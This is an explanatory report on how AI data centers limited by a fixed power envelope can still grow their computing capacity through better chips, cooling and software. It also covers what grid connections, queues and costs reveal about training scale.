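# Power-Limited AI Data Centers: Efficiency Gains at Fixed Megawatts and What Power Use Reveals about Training Scale

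## From electric power to computation

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. People usually describe its size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW). Suppose a developer has permission to draw 100 MW at one site and has filled the site with chips. New chips then arrive that do twice as much computation per watt. The developer could install just enough of them to do the same work with 50 MW, or fill the site again and do twice the computation with 100 MW. Someone who reads only the electricity meter would see consumption halve in the first case but would not detect the upgrade in the second.

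Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects developers to fill the site. In the keynote transcript from NVIDIA (2026), he tells customers that every data center is short of power and that "A one gigawatt factory will never become two", so they should want the most output per watt. Nvidia sells the chips, so this is also a sales pitch. Whether Huang is right depends on what limits the developer. The arithmetic is simpler and allows either outcome, and it starts with the electricity.

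### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy every hour, 2,400 MWh a day and 876,000 MWh a year. Dividing a year's energy use by the hours in a year gives the average power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing resources behind AI, does this for Seattle, which uses about 9 million MWh a year, and gets about 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts). Its *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses that figure to convey the size of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas.

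A grid connection limits power, whereas the electricity bill depends mostly on energy, and it is risky to infer one from the other. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that data centers use, on average, about 50% of their grid connection capacity. They attribute the gap to spare equipment and maintenance, and they warn that there is very little good data on it. The gap also arises because operators fill their halls with servers gradually and often ask for too large a connection at first, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

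"A 100 MW site" can mean a site with a 100 MW connection, one whose equipment could draw 100 MW, or one that draws 100 MW on average. The *power envelope* is the most electrical power a site can draw, given its grid connection, on-site generation and electrical equipment. *Facility power* is all the power a site can draw, including cooling and losses. Both are capacities, and the average metered power is usually lower.

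### From the grid to the chip

A large site gets its electricity from the grid, an on-site power plant, or both. Stargate Abilene, for example, was to start on its own natural gas plant and add a grid connection as it grew. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to ensure reliable supply. Diesel generators usually provide backup power.

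The voltage then comes down in steps. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in AI training, describes a typical chain. The utility delivers power at 13.8 kilovolts, and an on-site substation steps it down and feeds the switchgear. The power then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), whose batteries carry the load through short outages, and through distribution units to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. The processor runs on roughly one volt. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) details the last stretch with an example in which the rack receives alternating current at 240 volts. One converter turns this into direct current at 400 volts, a second lowers it to about 48 volts, and a third, close to the chip, lowers it to the voltage the processor needs.

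Every conversion turns some of the electricity into heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives typical losses of 2–3% in the site's own distribution lines, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators on the circuit board. Compounded, these losses amount to 15–23% of the electricity sent towards a chip. Most of the loss occurs in the last two steps, inside the rack.

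Nearly all the power that does arrive also becomes heat, concentrated in a small space. An Nvidia rack with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kilowatts for its successor, the Vera Rubin rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water circuit. Large outdoor machines then release it to the air. Some of these machines are chillers, which work like refrigerators and use a fair amount of electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7% of electricity consumption in efficient "hyperscale" data centers, which the biggest cloud companies run, and at over 30% in the less efficient data centers of ordinary firms.

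### How much of the power reaches the chips

*IT power* is the part of facility power that reaches servers, storage and networking equipment. The ratio between the two is the site's *peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness):

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

At a peak PUE of 1.25, a 100 MW site has 80 MW for its computers, and the other 20 MW goes to cooling, losses and lighting. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value.

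Companies normally publish the ordinary PUE instead, which is the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. It tends to be a little lower than the peak figure, because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days and a yearly average includes cooler ones. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025, and Smith and colleagues model an average of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024. The peak figure is the right one for calculating how many chips fit under a power limit, since the site has to stay within its limit on the hottest days too.

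Only part of the IT power reaches the chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI used specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems to estimate that GPUs take about 40% of a site's power when everything runs at full load. It assumed a peak PUE of 1.4. All IT equipment together takes 1.14 times the power of the servers, because it includes network switches and management machines. The servers take 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, because they also hold ordinary processors, internal links and other parts. At a 100 MW site, 71 MW therefore reaches the IT equipment, 63 MW the servers, and 41 MW the GPUs.

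That number depends on its assumptions. Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, reports that GPUs can take 50% to 60% of the energy in hyperscale data centers. Much of the disagreement is about building overhead. Keeping Epoch AI's figures for servers and networking but replacing the peak PUE of 1.4 with Google's yearly average of 1.09 raises the share to about 53%. The evidence probably supports nothing more precise than "roughly half, and often less."

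A more efficient power supply inside a rack saves electricity that already counts as IT power, so it does not improve the site's PUE and can even make it slightly worse. The benefit is that more chips can run on the same IT power.

### Counting computation

The basic unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Operations per second measure the rate of computation, as megawatts do for electricity, and total operations measure the amount, as megawatt-hours do. A site's *computing capacity* is the peak operations per second of all its AI chips. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train one model. For recent leading language models it is around 10²⁶, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

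Sites contain different chips, so analysts convert their capacity into a common unit. One *H100-equivalent* (H100e) is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 at 8-bit precision, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that number because it assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips part of the arithmetic. As far as Epoch AI knows, the big training runs do not use it. Chips do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so two capacities are comparable only if both refer to the same number format.

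*Compute per watt* is the peak operations per second a site gets for each watt of IT power. It is lower than the ratio on a chip's data sheet because the processors, switches and storage around the chip also use IT power. By Epoch AI's figures for the GB200, each watt of chip power requires about 1.74 watts of IT power.

Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory and, in large training runs, for one another. *Utilization* is the share of peak operations per second that a workload achieves. With 100,000 H100e, 10²⁶ operations would take six days at full peak and about two weeks at an illustrative utilization of 40%. The word has a second meaning in the energy literature. Smith and colleagues assume a "utilization" of 80% for training servers, but they average over the year and count a server in active training as almost fully used, whatever share of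 its peak operations it completes.

### The capacity identity

These definitions combine into one equation:

computing capacity = (facility power ÷ peak PUE) × compute per watt

The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict what a developer will do. It does list everything that can change. Take the 100 MW site again, with a peak PUE of 1.25 and chips that give 1,000 H100e for each megawatt of IT power. (The round number is of the right order. Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate Abilene, 2 × 10²¹ operations per second at a planned 1.2 GW, works out at a little over 800 H100e per megawatt of facility power if it refers to 8-bit operations, and the example gives 800.)

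| Case | Facility power | Peak PUE | IT power | H100e per MW of IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips | 100 MW | 1.25 | 80 MW | 1,000 | 80,000 H100e |
| New chips, same work | 50 MW | 1.25 | 40 MW | 2,000 | 80,000 H100e |
| New chips, full site | 100 MW | 1.25 | 80 MW | 2,000 | 160,000 H100e |
| New chips, full site, better cooling | 100 MW | 1.10 | 91 MW | 2,000 | 182,000 H100e |

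In three of the four rows, the site draws up to 100 MW, yet its computing capacity more than doubles from the first of those rows to the last. A power limit fixes only one of the three factors, so the other two can still change.

Peak PUE cannot fall below 1, where all the power would reach the computers, so even perfect cooling and lossless wiring would add only 25% to the original site's capacity. Compute per watt is not close to any such limit, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that it improves by roughly 40% a year. The record for IT power at a single site doubles every ten months, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. These rates imply a similar gain at the largest sites, of about 43% a year in computation per watt.

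### Training, experiments and serving users

A developer can use capacity for three activities. *Training* produces a model in a long run on thousands of connected chips. *Experiments* are the smaller runs, tests and failed attempts that come before it. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer users' requests.

Final training runs account for only a modest part of AI computation. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. Serving one reply takes about 100 trillion operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes as much computation as about a trillion replies, or a thousand for each user of a service with a billion users. Smith and colleagues assume, based on figures from a market research firm, that training used about 35% of the power consumed by American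 AI servers in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030.

The same chips can often do all of this work, and the developer can move them from one job to another without changing the building. The electrical load differs somewhat between jobs. Mughees and colleagues describe training as a load that stays near its maximum for days or months, with drops of a few seconds when the chips synchronize or save their progress. Demand from users varies with the time of day and the day of the week. But batteries and power supplies on the site can smooth the fast swings before they reach the grid, and a site may well run several kinds of work at once.

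### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can observe some factors in the equation much more easily than others. Epoch AI estimates the power of dozens of sites from satellite images, permits and other evidence of their equipment. Chillers have to stand outdoors to get rid of the heat, and a large site also needs a substation and usually rows of backup generators, which need air-quality permits that many local governments put online. The chips are indoors, so Epoch AI can often only infer their type from what the site's owner has been buying, and it frequently cannot tell which AI company uses the site or how much of the site that company uses. A training run has no outward sign that would appear in a photograph or a permit.

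Researchers and governments are interested in megawatts because power use is the part of AI development that is hardest to hide. But an observer who correctly measures the example site at 100 MW, and measures 100 MW again two years later, may have missed a rise in computing capacity from 80,000 to 160,000 H100e.

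## When power is the limit that binds

The site in the example doubles its computing capacity while staying at 100 MW only if its developer wants more computation and cannot easily get more power. A developer short of money or chips might leave part of the site empty, and one who could get another 50 MW next month might take it. So whether developers fill their sites depends on which input is scarce and for how long.

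### Binding constraints and shadow prices

A *binding constraint* is a limit whose relaxation would raise output while the other inputs stay as they are. In the simplest case a data center needs two inputs, chips and power:

chips running = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power needed per chip)

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need a site of about 131 MW, or 1.31 kW per chip, including their servers, cooling and a safety margin. A developer who owns 100,000 H100s but has only a 100 MW site can run about 76,000 of them. The other 24,000 sit idle, so more power would raise output immediately, but more chips would not. With a 150 MW site, all 100,000 would run, and the number of chips would limit output instead.

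The *shadow price of power* is the value a developer would gain from one more watt at a site, minus what the watt costs. It is zero for the developer with 150 MW. The developer with 100 MW could earn about $2.40 an hour from each idle chip, the rental rate Newkirk and colleagues use, if it had the 1.31 kilowatts to run it. The electricity would cost 11 cents at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average industrial price in Epoch AI's model of data center costs. That leaves $2.29, or about $1,750 per megawatt-hour above the electricity price of $83. A developer who still has to buy the chips would gain much less per watt, because the $2.40 would also have to cover the hardware.

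The definition suggests checking whether a company has more chips than it can power or more powered space than it has chips to fill. xAI's first data center in Memphis came close to the first case. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, enough for about 6,000 H100s at the rate above. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines there instead of waiting for a larger connection.

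Power shortages are probably more common than visible piles of idle chips, because companies try not to buy chips they cannot plug in and can send the ones they have to whichever site is ready. To tell whether power is the limit, an outsider often has to look at what developers pay extra to get sooner. The limit can differ between two sites of the same company, and can change at one site from this year to next.

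### Three claims about electricity

People who say that AI is short of power may mean that electricity is too expensive, that the country does not generate enough of it, or that a particular site cannot get a grid connection soon enough. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Price is the weakest of them. Inflation-adjusted American electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, and electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data center in Epoch AI's model. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributes up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. The increase matters a good deal to households but would rarely decide whether an AI site opens.

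A national shortage is more plausible, but so far the risk is limited to a few hours of peak demand each year. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, and data centers of all kinds use about 1.5% of the world's, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). In Texas, 42% of generating capacity sat unused for half of 2024. But PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, and the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028.

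Developers mostly get stuck on grid connections, since a finished data center without a substation can't use even cheap electricity from the next county. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) describes bottlenecks in regions where data centers arrive faster than power lines and plants, even though the country as a whole generates enough electricity.

### Queues, transformers and turbines

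Before a grid operator connects anything large, it simulates the effect on the network at peak demand, works out which lines and transformers need upgrading, and gives the applicant a price. Works in Progress reports that the median power plant took less than 20 months to get through this process in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate queue with similar rules, but good national figures for that queue seem to be missing.

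In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were in the queue to connect to the Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. Joining a queue costs little, so developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for the same project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can harm the projects behind it in the queue, because the operator may have to redo their studies.

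Equipment is scarce as well. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports waits of four or five years for transformers, compared with 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines. In advanced economies, new transmission lines take four to eight years to build, while a data center takes one to three, according to Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*. In some European hubs, a grid connection can take ten years. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer who applies for a grid connection when construction starts can easily finish the building before power is available.

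NYU DRI also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and blames power equipment. The cause is less certain than the delay. In a blog post on the computing shortage, Alderson also blames power, along with chips, memory and a lack of construction workers. Latitude Media cites a count of at least 16 projects, together worth $64 billion, that local officials have delayed or blocked because residents objected.

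Other heads of AI companies share Huang's view of power. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned Congress that energy supply will limit how much AI there can be. All three would benefit if governments made power easier to get, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. Ostrovsky describes how companies delayed by grid connections have turned to their own gas plants, which suggests that they value the time they save.

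### What a year of waiting costs

How much should a developer pay to avoid the queue? Newkirk and colleagues answered this in November 2026 with a model of a 100,000-chip training site at 4,317 locations across the contiguous United States. Each site must have enough power for its full load in at least 99% of the hours of the year. They compare four ways of supplying it:

- a connection to the grid;
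- a private gas plant with diesel backup;
- solar panels and batteries that feed an ordinary alternating-current (AC) system;
- solar panels and batteries that feed a direct-current (DC) system.

The last two differ in their wiring. Panels, batteries and chips all work with direct current, but ordinary data centers distribute alternating current, so solar power has to be converted to AC and back. The DC design avoids these conversions, so it wastes less electricity and needs fewer panels and batteries. On average, it is 9 cents per kilowatt-hour (18%) cheaper. In West Texas, the modeled cost is 27 cents per kilowatt-hour for DC and 33 cents for AC.

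By the usual measure, lifetime cost divided by lifetime energy, a grid connection beats all the private systems almost everywhere. Newkirk and colleagues then add the computation that the developer loses before the power arrives:

speed-adjusted cost = present value of (capital costs + running costs + lost computation) ÷ present value of energy delivered

lost computation = number of chips × hours of waiting × $2.40

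For 100,000 chips, a one-year delay costs $2.1 billion. If the site draws 100 MW on average, DC solar at the West Texas cost of 27 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $237 million a year, while grid power at Houston's 5.5 cents comes to about $48 million. Starting a year sooner with solar would therefore pay for about eleven years of the more expensive electricity, at an extra $189 million a year.

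| Way of supplying the site | Assumed time to power | Share of locations where it is cheapest | Share if gas takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| AC solar and batteries | 2 years | about 0% | about 0% |
| Private gas plant | 4 years | about 0% | 35.2% |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years, by state | about 15% | 9.2% |

The grid is still the better choice where connections are quick and solar is a poor alternative. In East Texas and Georgia, industrial electricity costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years. Maine has little sun but the fastest connections in the country. The choice also depends on the value of a chip-hour. At the median location, DC solar is better than the grid if an hour on an H100 is worth more than $1.61, but this threshold is below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in the cloudiest.

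The formula counts all 100,000 chips as idle for every hour of waiting, so it assumes that power is the binding constraint. A developer who can use the chips elsewhere, or buy them later, loses less. The grid wait times are also a proxy, taken from the queues for power plants. Some of the protective equipment for a large DC system is not yet on the market.

The ranking of solar above gas seems less reliable to me than the model's result about speed, because real developers don't have to choose one source for the life of the site. The speed comparison also leaves out sites that start on temporary turbines and move to the grid later, as xAI planned to do in Memphis.

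Smaller gas turbines can also start operating sooner than the model allows. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for large efficient plants. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plan for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power.

### The case that power is less of a bottleneck

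Epoch AI's article makes the fullest argument against treating power as the main limit on American AI. It first claims that American power supply has barely grown for decades because demand was flat, not because the country can no longer build, as many people think. Prices were flat too, and they would have risen if supply had been falling short.

Epoch AI then assumes an aggressive 100 GW of AI demand in the United States by 2030 and looks for ways to meet it.

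- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to build over 200 GW between them by 2030. The United States accounts for 20% to 40% of the big makers' revenue. If it takes a similar share of the turbines, that is 40 to 80 GW, and AI would have to compete for it with other buyers.
- **Solar.** At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, five years of installation add 200 GW. Because the sun does not always shine, Epoch AI counts only a fifth of this, or 40 GW.
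- **Flexible demand.** Grids have spare capacity except at their peaks. If data centers cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, at the right times, the existing grid could supply about 76 GW of them. A cut of 1% would make room for 126 GW.

The last estimate, and the least tested, comes from researchers at Duke University, whose work is the subject of the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. Epoch AI concedes that the estimate may be too optimistic and that nobody has tried a similar arrangement at such a scale, though Google has agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

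Epoch AI concludes that power will add months, not years, to construction times. Its main reason is that chips cost about ten times as much as power, so companies that can afford the chips will pay whatever it takes to run them.

### Electricity against capital

Epoch AI estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build and equip, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Drawing a gigawatt for a full year uses 8.76 million MWh, which costs about $0.6 billion at $70 per MWh. Epoch AI's cost model gives almost the same annual electricity cost, but it uses a higher price, includes some power for cooling, and has servers running at 71% of capacity on average.

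Other estimates also put a year of electricity far below the capital cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the electricity at $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Information reports that Huang estimated the capital cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt.

Epoch AI converts capital costs into annual payments that cover wear and financing, so that they can be compared with yearly bills. At 24% a year for servers and 13% for buildings, the payments are $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion. A fully equipped gigawatt data center without power therefore costs its owner about $650 million a month, slightly more than a year of electricity. Tripling the electricity price would add $1.2 billion a year, so a developer could pay triple for more than six years and still save money if doing so brought the site online one year sooner. The incentive is weaker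 before the servers arrive, because the empty buildings cost only about $130 million a month.

These figures show that developers can pay a great deal for faster power, but not that power is plentiful. An input can be a tiny part of the budget and still limit everything else, and the cheaper it is relative to the equipment it runs, the higher its shadow price when it runs short. A single developer can outbid another buyer for a turbine due next year, but if every developer tries, the price rises and the number of turbines stays the same until the factories expand. Developers do have some room to outbid other buyers, since GE Vernova describes only "a small portion" of the orders in its backlog as related to data centers and AI.

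Epoch AI and Newkirk and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect developers to accept expensive electricity in exchange for speed, and at $650 million a month, even the delays of months that Epoch AI expects would be expensive. They differ on how long the delays last once companies stop relying on the grid. The record for IT power at a single site doubles every ten months, which favors Epoch AI because such growth would be surprising if power firmly limited the industry. It seems likely that power will limit many American sites for a while and that the industry as a whole will keep finding more of it at a higher price.

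### Chips, memory and money

Other inputs, such as chips, can be scarcer than power. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) summarizes a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov, who compare the amount of text that American AI systems produce with the amount that the available electricity could support. At 2024 levels, they find about 125 tokens (word fragments) per person per day, against an energy ceiling of about 44,500, and conclude that the number of installed chips was the limit. They expect power to become the limit by 2028. Their ceiling is for the whole country, so it is little help in judging whether a given site can get a connection.

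Memory has also become a serious problem. Alderson shows that the price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports his view that memory and processors will limit AI by 2030 and that "Scaling power in the US will not be a problem".

A Stanford course page reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares annual growth of 45% in chip production, 28% in memory bandwidth and 15% in energy capacity, and reasons that the slowest sets the pace because a data center needs all three. This only follows if the inputs start out in balance. An input that grows slowly can remain abundant for years if it starts out plentiful, and AI can take a growing share of the electricity that other users already consume.

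Some in the industry think money will run out first. A panel hosted by The Information discussed capital as the primary bottleneck, and Epoch AI expected five large technology companies' spending on equipment and buildings to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic, which announced the program when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Google or Broadcom, which supply the chips, back much of the debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without such backing, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI judges that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term.

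In the same deals, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack leases from several developers because each already has a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment.

In China, chips appear to run short before power does. Export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, while the country is building power plants quickly. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds. The categories differ, and solar panels produce much less than their rated capacity on average, but the gap is wide. Epoch AI argues that China would trail in computation even with unlimited power, and it estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You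 in China vs America?* notes that the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip might ease the shortage.

### How fixed is a power envelope?

Where power does bind, how long the limit lasts depends on several things that change at different speeds. The connection agreement sets how much the site may draw from the grid, and the substation and its transformers set how much they can physically deliver. Raising either limit usually requires a new study and new equipment, with the waits described above. Gas turbines, like backup generators, need air-quality permits.

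On-site generation is the fastest way to add a large amount of power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. But small turbines can cost over 50% more than large efficient plants, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in the Memphis neighborhoods around xAI's site. Few companies are likely to match 122 days now that so many want the same turbines.

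Batteries and solar panels can reduce the grid capacity that a connected site needs, but only slightly. Butt, Fatima and Li (2026), in *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, modeled a Houston site with 100 MW of IT capacity and a peak demand of 87.9 MW to find how small its connection could be for a given investment. Spending $10 million reduced the requirement by 3.9 MW (4.4%), and spending $100 million reduced it by 5.3 MW (6.1%).

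The reason is that this site's demand is almost flat, with an average of 83.3 MW. A battery charges when demand is low and discharges when it is high, so here it has little peak to reduce. The same $100 million saved 13.3% at a site whose load rose and fell with business hours. At the flat site, the first 3.9 MW cost about $2.6 million per megawatt, far less than the $38 million it takes to build and equip a megawatt of IT power. The remaining 1.4 MW cost about $62 million per megawatt.

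Developers can also delay work or move it between sites. Butt and colleagues found that delaying 5% of the load by up to an hour reduced the size of the grid connection by 3.3% without any investment. In a simulation of three data centers on a standard test network, Wu and colleagues found that flexible scheduling raised the capacity the network could host by 34%, from 4,635 to 6,232 MW. Delaying work alone raised it by 21% and moving work between sites alone raised it by 5%, so combining them gained more than the sum of the two.

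These results are compatible. The network in the simulation by Wu and colleagues is congested only at certain places and hours, so a data center that avoids those hours can use a lot of idle capacity the rest of the time. The Houston site has the same cap every hour and is always busy, so it can't move work to a less busy hour. The Duke estimate of 76 GW uses the same idea as the simulation and also depends on data centers reducing their power use when grid operators ask.

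The utility can sometimes increase a site's capacity more than the developer can. Fatima and Li (2026), in *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity*, studied one congested point on a model of a local network, which could support about 10.5 MW of IT capacity. Flexibility inside the data center added 2% to 5%. Opening and closing network switches to route power over less congested lines added over 40%, and combining all the measures raised the total to between 15.3 and 16.0 MW. The gain varied greatly with location, and a site of this size is tiny by the standards of AI training.

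A *flexible connection* puts such arrangements into a contract. The utility connects the site before finishing the upgrades, and the site agrees to draw less power at peak times. The envelope then varies by the hour, staying large for most of the year and shrinking on the hottest afternoons. The technology seems workable on a small scale. Butt and colleagues cite a trial in which a cluster of 256 GPUs cut its power by 25% for three hours while maintaining its service. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that an advisory board to the US energy secretary still sees a need for new power plants that can run at any time.

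Over a few months, then, a site without room for turbines can change its power supply by only a few percent. Over several years, the limit can rise substantially. Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 GW by 2029, spread over seven American sites. In the meantime, a developer waiting for more power can still increase computation within the old limit. If compute per watt keeps improving by about 40% a year, a developer who waits four years for a new line could nearly quadruple its computation before the line arrives.

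## Ways to get more computation from the same megawatts

That near-quadrupling in four years assumes the developer changes only its chips. Better cooling, tighter power budgets and better software can each multiply that gain. In the capacity identity (facility power divided by peak PUE, times compute per watt), better cooling lowers peak PUE, while newer chips and tighter power budgets raise compute per watt. Software is not in the identity because it increases the useful work a site does without changing its peak speed.

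### Why newer chips do more per watt

A chip uses energy whenever a transistor switches or a number moves from one place to another. Smaller transistors need less energy per switch. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) attributes the H100's efficiency partly to its 4-nanometer manufacturing process and tensor cores. A tensor core only multiplies blocks of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. It uses less energy fetching and decoding instructions because each instruction covers many multiplications, whereas an ordinary processor needs an instruction for each small step.

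Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than multiplying it, so designers stack the memory right beside the processor and reuse each number as often as they can. They also reduce the number of bits that have to move. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes one such method in Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. A Rubin chip can store each of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as a 3-bit code and expand the code only when it multiplies. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that this shrinks a model with 2.8 trillion weights from about 1,488 gigabytes to about 1,094, which cuts the bits to be moved by about a quarter.

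The biggest recent gains come from using fewer bits per number. AI chips can use 16, 8 or 4. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they need less storage and simpler circuits. On the H100, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the peak speed.

### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that energy efficiency doubles every two years over the long run. The table compares four generations of Nvidia chips by peak speed divided by maximum power. The speeds, which don't assume sparsity, come from Nvidia's data sheets for the GB200, GB300 and Rubin.

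| Chip | Maximum power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| GB200 (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| GB300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

(Trillions of operations per second for each watt of chip power.)

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin does only 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the H100 did four years earlier, a gain of about 12% a year. In 8-bit arithmetic it does 3.4 times as much, a gain of 36% a year. Comparing the H100 at 16 bits with Rubin at 4 bits gives a factor of almost 14, but most of that comes from using fewer bits. So 40% a year still looks like a fair rate for 8-bit work, but it's much too high for anything that needs 16 bits.

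The GB300 is less efficient than the GB200 at 16 and 8 bits, because it matches the GB200's speed in each format but has a maximum power 200 watts higher. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* shows that the improvement went into 4-bit arithmetic and memory. However, a GB300 may draw less than its maximum power on 8-bit work.

Rubin's power is the least certain number in the table because it comes from early guidance in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. Nvidia's documentation now lists a maximum of 227 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 3.2 kW per GPU including the rest of the rack's equipment. If that equipment uses the same share of the power as in a GB200 rack, the chip itself can draw nearly 2.1 kW, and Rubin's efficiency figures should be about an eighth lower.

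Computation per watt varies between chips. According to Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e delivered 1.7 times as much 8-bit computation per watt as Nvidia's H100 in 2024. The H20, which Nvidia sold in China, delivered about a quarter as much per watt as the H100.

Shorter number formats save energy, but by less than the increase in peak chip speed suggests. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of training a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. It estimates that training took 3.63 joules per token at 16 bits and 2.46 at 8 bits, including cooling. Switching to 8 bits doubled the chips' peak speed but yielded only about 1.5 times as many tokens from the same energy.

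The average efficiency of all a company's chips rises more slowly than the efficiency of its newest ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year, so its computation per megawatt rose by about a third annually. That estimate assumes the chips' rated efficiency, so it isn't an independent check on the 40%.

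### Cooling and power conversion

If a 100 MW site lowers its peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2, its IT power rises from 71.4 to 83.3 MW, or by 17%:

(100 ÷ 1.2) ÷ (100 ÷ 1.4) = 1.4 ÷ 1.2 = 1.17

Lowering power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.2 to 1.1 would add 9% more computation, and lowering it from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 would add another 10%. Going all the way from 1.4 to 1.0 would add 40%, about as much as one year of progress in chips.

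The starting value of 1.4 is approximate. Epoch AI got it by averaging the Uptime Institute's figure of 1.44 for data centers over 30 MW and SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for AI data centers with Nvidia chips.

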